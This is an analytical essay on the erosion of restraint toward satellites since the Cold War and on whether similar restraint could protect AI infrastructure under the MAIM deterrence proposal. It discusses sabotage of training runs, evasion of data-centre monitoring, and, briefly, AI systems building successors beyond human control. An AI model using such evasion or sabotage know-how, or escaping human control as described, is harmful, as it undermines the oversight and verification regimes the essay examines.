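No state is known to have destroyed another's satellite since the Cold War, but other forms of restraint have weakened. Between 2007 and 2021, four states shot down their own satellites. In 2026, the last treaty clause protecting American and Russian reconnaissance satellites expired, the United States admitted having weapons in orbit, and American officials said China had used a weapon from space.

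### Four states shoot down their own satellites

In January 2007 China used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites. It was the first weapons test to destroy an orbiting target in more than 20 years. The United States, India and Russia later shot down satellites too. The altitudes and debris counts below are approximate.

| Date | State | Target | Altitude | Trackable debris |
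|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | 865 km | More than 3,000 pieces |
| February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a failed reconnaissance satellite | 250 km | 175 pieces |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | 280 km | 130 pieces |
| November 2021 | Russia | Kosmos-1408, a dead Soviet signals-interception satellite | 480 km | More than 1,500 pieces |

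Each state destroyed its own satellite, as the United States had done in 1985, so none of these events broke the practice of leaving other countries' satellites alone.

The American government said it fired in 2008 because the satellite was already falling and carried a tank of toxic fuel. But it used an interceptor built for missile defence, which showed that such a weapon could also destroy a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that hitting a satellite is often easier than hitting a warhead, because a satellite follows a predictable path while a warhead can arrive at any time among decoys. A missile can also usually lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km could have reached any of the four targets in the table. Any country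 with advanced missile defences and good tracking is therefore close to having an anti-satellite weapon.

Debris from the American and Indian shots fell out of orbit within a few years. The Chinese test took place at an altitude where the air is so thin that fragments can stay in orbit for decades. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The Chinese test alone produced more than 40 per cent of the 6,904 pieces.

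These tests raise a problem for Moltz's theory that states learned to protect orbits they all needed. India's test fits the theory, since India said it had chosen a low target to limit debris, but Russia's does not. The effects of the Chinese test were well known by 2021, yet Russia created debris that forced seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their capsules.

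### The American pledge of 2022

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles against satellites. That December the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, according to the Lowy Institute essay *Golden Dome*. About three dozen countries have made the pledge, but China and Russia voted against the resolution.

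The resolution does not bind anyone, and the pledge leaves a state free to:

- build and deploy the missiles;
- practise by aiming at an empty point in space or at a ballistic missile;
- test weapons launched from orbit, lasers and jammers; and
- destroy satellites in a war.

This narrowness avoids a problem that negotiators faced in 1978–79, when they struggled to define an anti-satellite weapon. The use of a missile to shatter an object in orbit can be identified without such a definition, and other countries can see the debris.

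Any American president can drop the pledge, because Congress has not written it into law. Congress used its control of spending to stop tests in 1985. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed, however, and the Lowy essay found no later bill that would make the pledge binding. In July 2026 American diplomats told a UN working group that they preferred voluntary rules. None of the seven proposals they listed for responsible behaviour mentioned the pledge.

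Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would stop the interceptors planned for Golden Dome. The United States calls bans on technologies unworkable and prefers rules about behaviour. The Lowy essay concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. The American pledge fits that description, since the United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. The Soviet Union had likewise already carried out 20 interception tests when it announced its moratorium in 1983.

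No destructive anti-satellite missile test is known to have occurred since 2021. That is weak evidence that the pledge not to conduct such tests works, because 11 years passed between the American satellite shootdown in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019 without any pledge.

### The alleged Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. American intelligence repeated the charge in 2025, describing "a new satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon", as quoted in *A New Era*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and the officials did not say that Russia had put one there.

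President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the treaty. China abstained. Russia argued that the resolution should have opposed weapons of every kind in space. The veto prolonged suspicion but does not prove the charge, and the United States has not published evidence that outsiders could check.

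If the charge is true, it is a serious problem for the theory that shared danger produces restraint. Radiation from a nuclear explosion in orbit would harm Russian and Chinese satellites too, a danger that had discouraged Soviet designers from using nuclear warheads. But Russia now has less to lose in space than the Soviet Union did. CSIS describes its space industry as declining and warns that shrinking shared interests could make Moscow more likely to act as a spoiler.

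Russia may also have more reason to want a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. An interceptor that destroys one satellite at a time can do little against a network of thousands, but a nuclear explosion could disable many of them. A state will hold back out of concern for shared orbits only if it values its own satellites more than the chance to destroy its rival's.

### The end of the promise not to interfere

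In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which include the satellites used to count missiles. Later treaties repeated the promise for half a century. The last was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired on 5 February 2026. Krepon mentions two other treaties that contained similar language, but START II of 1993 never took effect, and the US Senate refused to ratify the nuclear test ban of 1996. For the first time since 1972, no treaty in force between the United States and Russia forbids interference with these satellites.

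The promise had already become less secure. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and stopped exchanging data in 2023, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's three main numerical limits for another year. The treaty expired without an American answer, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Even if the United States had accepted, the promise might not have survived, because the offer concerned numbers of weapons.

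Some legal protection remains.

| Rule | What it still requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter | No use of force against another state | Allows self-defence |
| Outer Space Treaty | No nuclear weapons in orbit; consultation before harmful interference | Allows other weapons in orbit |
| American-Soviet agreement of 1971 | Notice of interference with missile-warning systems, if it could risk nuclear war | Does not forbid interference or bind China |
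| Laws of war | Attacks only on military targets, with limits on civilian harm | A satellite that serves an army may be a lawful target |

Pobjie's *Outer Space, Military Uses of* explains that international law applies in space, so the Charter and the laws of war apply there. These rules are general, whereas the lost clause barred two particular governments from interfering with a particular group of instruments.

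The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) argues that New START's non-interference clause also reassured each side about its early-warning satellites. If one of these satellites stopped working now, analysts could suspect an attack. But they could have suspected one before the treaty expired, too, because it was always doubtful that the clause covered warning satellites. Reconnaissance satellites lost more protection when New START expired. For warning satellites, the 1971 agreement to report interference matters more than the clause.

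Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, written before New START's extension in 2021, proposes replacing the clause with a broader peacetime ban on interference with all satellites, including commercial ones. China would also join. Cheap sensors on new satellites would record suspected attacks, which could ease the long-standing problem of telling a laser or jammer from a breakdown. According to the essay, however, the ban would probably not hold in a war.

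### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force". The country had never acknowledged such weapons before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink did not say how many there were or how they worked. *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space* (O'Meara, 2026) reports speculation that they are jammers but does not rule out something more destructive.

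The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might use them to disable satellites that help an enemy fight on Earth. In 1976, President Ford's advisers wanted an interceptor for the same purpose.

O'Meara thinks the announcement was mainly meant to deter. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so disclosure makes sense, but such a vague disclosure also encourages rivals to prepare for the worst. In December, Meink gave a longer explanation, quoted in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander* (Altman, 2026). He said the United States and its allies had "really restricted" their development of space weapons to discourage others, until decades of growing Chinese testing made that restraint irresponsible.

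That account describes restraint as conditional, which is convenient for an official defending a new policy. China could answer that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, shot down a satellite in 2008 and now plans to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals also have difficulty responding to restraint in secret programmes because they cannot see it.

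China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and said China opposed an arms race there, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). Russia said space should be free of weapons and repeated its call for a binding agreement. Like the Soviet draft of 1981, the treaty Russia and China have proposed would ban weapons in orbit but not missiles launched from the ground.

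China conducted its own test about six weeks after the American announcement. The first reports, published in December, mix public statements with claims by anonymous sources.

| Claim about the October test | Basis |
|---|---|
| China used a weapon from space | Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said so publicly |
| The weapon was meant for air and missile defence | Paparo |
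| It came from a satellite called Shiyan-33 | Three anonymous sources |
| It fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth | The same three sources |
| The missile took off from Taiyuan on 31 October | Independent observers matched the satellite's path to a reported launch; unconfirmed |
| The projectile hit the missile | Unknown |
| The test left no dangerous debris | Two anonymous sources |

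The anonymous account of the satellite and its target comes from *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The sources on debris spoke to ABC News for *China tested space weapon in October* (2026), and a Pentagon official told ABC that the department was "aware of China's recent space weapon test". Altman writes that Paparo's remarks officially confirmed the satellite's role, but the remarks he quotes do not name Shiyan-33. Paparo also said China had used a launch from the ground to mask the test, so the missile could have been a target, a distraction or both.

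This may have been the first attempt from space to hit a missile in flight. Paparo called it the first use of a weapon from space, but Soviet interceptors attacked targets from orbit as early as 1968, and the American military said in 2020 that Russia had tested a weapon in orbit against targets in space.

China has neither confirmed nor denied the test. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin told reporters on 8 December that China opposed "baseless hype" about a Chinese threat in space, according to China Military Online's *China opposes baseless hype of so-called China space threat* (2026). *Hype of alleged Chinese space weapon test* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites an unnamed expert who accused Washington of using such claims to justify its own weapons.

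A single armed satellite would be nearly useless as a missile shield, because it passes over any launch site only briefly. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Reuters that covering the Earth would take "thousands and thousands" of interceptors. The same satellite could be useful much sooner against other satellites, because their paths are known in advance. Golden Dome creates the same worry for China. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, and the Space Force aims for a first interceptor test in 2028.

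### Restraint in actual wars

Recent wars test restraint somewhat better than the Cold War did, because states able to destroy satellites have fought opponents who relied on them. Even so, the Secure World Foundation found in its 2026 report that in active conflicts, countries were using only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming and false signals.

The war in Ukraine is the most informative case. Ukrainian forces depend heavily on Starlink, a network of communications satellites owned by the American company SpaceX. Three months before its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia proved it could destroy a satellite, and in October of that year a Russian diplomat said that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. During the war, Russia has jammed signals but is not known to have destroyed a satellite.

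Fear of a wider war with the United States could explain this restraint, as Krepon and Clary's account of the Cold War would suggest. An attack may also have seemed futile, because losing a few satellites from a network of thousands would hardly affect Ukraine. The second explanation is less reassuring because it would not apply to a large reconnaissance satellite that its owner could not quickly replace.

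The United States has been in a similar position since it and Israel went to war against Iran in February 2026. The Arms Control Association cites a CNN report, based on American officials and intelligence sources, that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia on 27 March. The attack wounded 12 Americans and destroyed a radar aircraft. There is no report that the United States destroyed a Russian satellite in response, though it is harder to know whether it jammed one.

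### What has changed since the Cold War

The United States, Russia and China are now the three main rivals in space. China never joined the promises that Washington and Moscow made about each other's satellites, and it has shown little interest in limits on its nuclear forces. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insists that future arms control include it. Conditional restraint is also harder among three states than between two. If the United States builds a weapon in response to a Russian one, China has to consider that weapon too, and may build its own even though it did not start the exchange.

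In the 1970s, the ocean-surveillance satellites that guided missiles to ships were the main ones that were not tolerated. Armed forces now routinely use satellites to find targets, guide weapons and control drones, so the kind of satellite that Ford's advisers thought worth attacking has become much more common.

Private companies own many of the satellites that armies use. The old treaty clauses protected state-owned instruments, and CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026* (2026) notes growing doubt about whether commercial satellites are legitimate military targets. Large constellations make shooting down individual satellites less worthwhile but jamming more attractive. Iran has sent false signals to disrupt Starlink. A government that interferes with such a network may affect customers in countries outside the war.

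The most dangerous change may be in how early-warning satellites are used. During the Cold War, destroying one would have brought little benefit in a conventional war. American warning satellites now also detect shorter-range missiles, as they did when Iran fired on bases in Iraq in 2020, and their warnings help troops take cover and defences respond. An enemy therefore has a reason to disable them even in a conventional war.

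Distance also protects warning satellites less than it once did. CSIS reports increasingly sophisticated close approaches by Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit, and the Russian satellite Luch spent years moving around the same belt. In September 2026 American forces also practised manoeuvres at that altitude. A commander in a conventional war might soon have the means and a reason to attack a warning satellite, and the government that lost it could still interpret the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

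## Whether the restraint carries over to AI infrastructure

No treaty specifically protects AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supplies and communication links used to train and run advanced AI. Under the best-known proposal for keeping the peace over it, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it. This is nearly the opposite of the restraint that spared satellites, because it relies on threats to attack the infrastructure, although both depend on rivals being able to watch each other.

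### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, might develop new weapons so quickly that nobody could resist. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

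The three authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this could turn a small lead into a very large one. They also think people could lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even a country's allies a reason to object.

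A state that felt threatened could respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run.
3. It attacks the project's computers openly.
4. It destroys data centres or their power supplies.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that such an escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the attacks get worse. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough.

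The proposal includes several ways to keep a dispute from growing into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would not accept. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

States would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that nobody could sabotage them. The superpowers followed a similar logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

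The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds rather than punishing an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM would work even if nobody could identify the saboteur, because a government that expected its training runs to fail would have less reason to start them.

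### The main objections

No single event marks the point at which an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a new model that is good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Its developers cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. He also doubts that automated AI research would make a good threshold, because rivals might have very little time between detecting it and facing a decisive advantage.

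Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the American power grid.

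The power grid is an easier case, however, because everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody knew in advance how large a blackout would bring a nuclear response. A government watching a rival's AI research would have to decide whether anything dangerous had happened. It would be the only judge of that, as a government would have been under the hostile-acts exception that Soviet negotiators wanted in 1978–79.

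Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines how hard it is for governments to observe AI development. They can count chips and data centres fairly easily, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than leading American models cost. Governments could also be alarmed without cause, for example if they took chips stockpiled for a national cloud-computing service as evidence of a race to superintelligence. Arnold adds that the work is spread across many laboratories, and that a spy who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods.

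Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it cannot detect the crossing, so it cannot use that threat to obtain the inspections it needs to detect it. His argument is convincing for thresholds based on what a model can do, but less so for very large data centres, which foreign governments can already find without inspections.

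Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Developers could restore an earlier version of a damaged model and continue. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

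More violent attacks might cause longer delays, but they would be riskier. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might prefer American dominance to that risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even if they only slowed a project. The target would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But this is a more modest claim than saying that threats would deter the target. Abecassis has taken part in exercises where players representing the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other and both carried on. He concedes that a few exercises are limited evidence.

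Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole sequence is:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
- If both happened, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

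Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make attacks less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose making AI development more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The Office of Technology Assessment had given similar advice about satellites. But resilience conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because better protection makes the milder forms of sabotage less effective.

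### Why a data centre is not like a reconnaissance satellite

A Cold War reconnaissance satellite could benefit even the country it photographed, because it made arms limits easier for its owner to accept. A data centre that trains a powerful model gives a rival no such benefit, and is more like the missile silos that those satellites photographed.

The closer match to the satellite is whatever lets governments watch AI projects, which could include satellites, inspectors, cameras inside data centres and devices that report how chips are being used. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work and the ability to disrupt it. An attack on the monitoring system might then be more dangerous than an attack on a data centre. A government that suddenly lost sight of a rival's project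 might assume that the rival was about to succeed, much as a government that lost its warning satellites could fear a nuclear attack.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this comparison. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence. One paragraph of the treaty forbids states to hide AI chips or split them into smaller groups to avoid monitoring. The notes on that paragraph cite four Cold War agreements that banned interference with national technical means, including the two signed in 1972. However, the paragraph is closer to the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment than to the ban on interference.

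Arnold mentions that the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying and asks whether the United States and China would accept each other's. One can infer from the Cold War record that monitoring systems, rather than data centres, are the true counterpart of reconnaissance satellites, but this inference goes further than either work.

### What satellites can see of AI projects

Satellites can already track the construction of large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images at 50 cm resolution show the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large fans on cooling towers. Seeing the smaller fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires a resolution better than 30 cm. The report examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found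 that company announcements did not always match what was visible on the ground.

Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building or what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Infrared images may show that a site is operating, because constantly running chips and their cooling keep the site within a narrow temperature range.

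Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures their size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
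| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition test by Joshua Clymer that detected every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but owners can also hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

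*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres. However, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether such sites could be large enough to train the most advanced models.

How much this matters depends on the limit monitors have to enforce. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. They estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that total. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, in a building that satellites might well miss. Some other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take 1,000 H100s about 32 years to reach and 10,000 H100s more than three.

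Satellites would therefore be far more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one. But a high limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build dangerous systems with fewer calculations.

Missiles were easier to count than data centres, and their number was a fair guide to the threat, but the number of data centres is a poorer guide to what an AI system can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control instruments make physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

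Private organisations also monitor data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, uses free satellite images and buys others from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located sites containing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. The Cold War promises about national technical means covered governments' own instruments, so they would not clearly have protected these commercial satellites.

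Images used to monitor data centres can also help a missile planner target them, for example by showing where a cooling plant stands. Camera satellites had this double use in the Cold War too, but it is more awkward under MAIM, which depends on rivals being able both to watch a project and to wreck it.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. The United States and Israel had just launched a major assault on Iran, and Iran was responding with strikes on several countries in the region.

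*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates. Accounts of a third site, in Bahrain, differ. Kahn (2026) counts it among three that drones or missiles struck, while Amazon said a drone hit nearby and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The best-supported count is therefore two direct hits and one case of damage from a near miss.

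Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Two of the three "availability zones" in its Emirates region went offline. These zones are separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another, so losing two at once removed much of the backup they provide. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services were disrupted. Customers had trouble with banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Amazon warned that it expected recovery "to be prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to The Nation Thailand.

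Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre organisation cited in the article, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. It adds that the American military, which used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

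These attacks were not an example of MAIM, because the data centres provided general cloud services and the reports do not describe anyone developing superintelligence there. Iran was also already at war, so the attacks show little about how rivals would behave in peacetime. But they do weaken the hope that heavy civilian use will protect data centres. Iran attacked data centres in countries that were not leading the war against it, despite the likely effect on banks and other businesses. It also needed only drones, which cannot reach a satellite.

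### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computers in space, where solar panels can work almost continuously. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network that its developers hope to expand to about 2,800. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

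These first satellites were experiments. Matching the computing power of a 10 MW data centre would take 10,000 satellites like Starcloud's, and the largest networks were still proposals when the companies announced them.

Existing weapons could reach computing satellites in low orbit. Google's published design places 81 satellites in a cluster about 2 km across, at an altitude of about 650 km. In 2007 China destroyed a satellite more than 200 km higher. Fragments from one shattered satellite could also hit others in such a tight cluster. A network of many thousands of satellites would, like Starlink, be less vulnerable to interceptors than to jamming or a nuclear explosion.

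Other governments could track computing satellites more easily than they could find a hidden data centre on land. But they could not send inspectors to examine the chips, so they would not know what the computers were doing.

### How the targets compare

The entries for computing satellites and AI monitoring are mostly inferences, because few of these systems exist yet.

| | Reconnaissance and warning satellites | Data centres on land | Computing satellites | Systems that monitor AI |
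|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to both sides | High in peacetime | Low for a rival | Low for a rival | High, if both want proof of restraint |
| Civilian use | Little | Heavy | Heavy, if commercial plans succeed | Some, through commercial images |
| Visibility of an attack | Clear if shattered, unclear if jammed or dazzled | Clear if bombed, often unclear if hacked | Clear if shattered, unclear if jammed or hacked | Clear if a state expels inspectors, unclear if a sensor fails |
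| Ease of repair | Needs a new launch | Slow, but work may move elsewhere | Needs a new launch, but a large network can absorb losses | Easy on the ground if the host state agrees, otherwise a new launch |
| Link to nuclear warning | Direct for warning satellites | Usually none | None in the plans described | Indirect, if the same satellites also watch nuclear forces |
| Legal protection | General law since New START expired in 2026 | General laws of war | General space law and laws of war | General law, unless a new treaty adds more |

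Data centres on land differ most from the satellites the superpowers spared. They have little value to a rival, and losing one would not usually make a government fear a nuclear attack.

### Whether to expect restraint

Fear of escalation is the best reason to expect that nuclear-armed states will not attack each other's data centres. Destroying a satellite kills nobody, but a missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would hit the territory of a nuclear power and probably kill people. Delaney notes that such a strike would be far outside accepted behaviour and that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. "No missiles at data centres" is also a simple rule, like the "no gas" understanding Schelling described.

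A rule against all sabotage would be much harder to keep than a rule against physical destruction. If a training run failed, its owner might not know whether to blame a foreign government, a faulty chip or a software mistake. Cold War satellite owners had the same difficulty with lasers and jammers. Delaney regards cyberattacks between states as already normal, so any restraint over AI would probably cover physical destruction first and might never extend to covert interference.

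The strongest argument against expecting restraint is that the stakes are higher with AI. Neither superpower had much to gain from destroying a satellite in peacetime, whereas a government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence might think it would lose everything by waiting. In Axelrod's game, cooperation depends on players expecting another round, and a government that thought its rival's next model would end the competition for good would have little reason to expect one.

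More states could also start an attack. The superpowers had only each other to deal with for most of the Cold War, but MAIM would have to restrain every country able to damage a data centre. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Restraint towards monitoring systems is more plausible. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check the other's compliance and so have a reason to tolerate being watched, as the superpowers did from the 1970s. Satellites suit this because they can observe a country without its permission. But the superpowers counted each other's missiles for years, and neither expected the other to win the Cold War by secretly building a few more. A state that planned to break an AI agreement might need to hide its work for only a few months, and blinding the satellites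 could be worth the risk.
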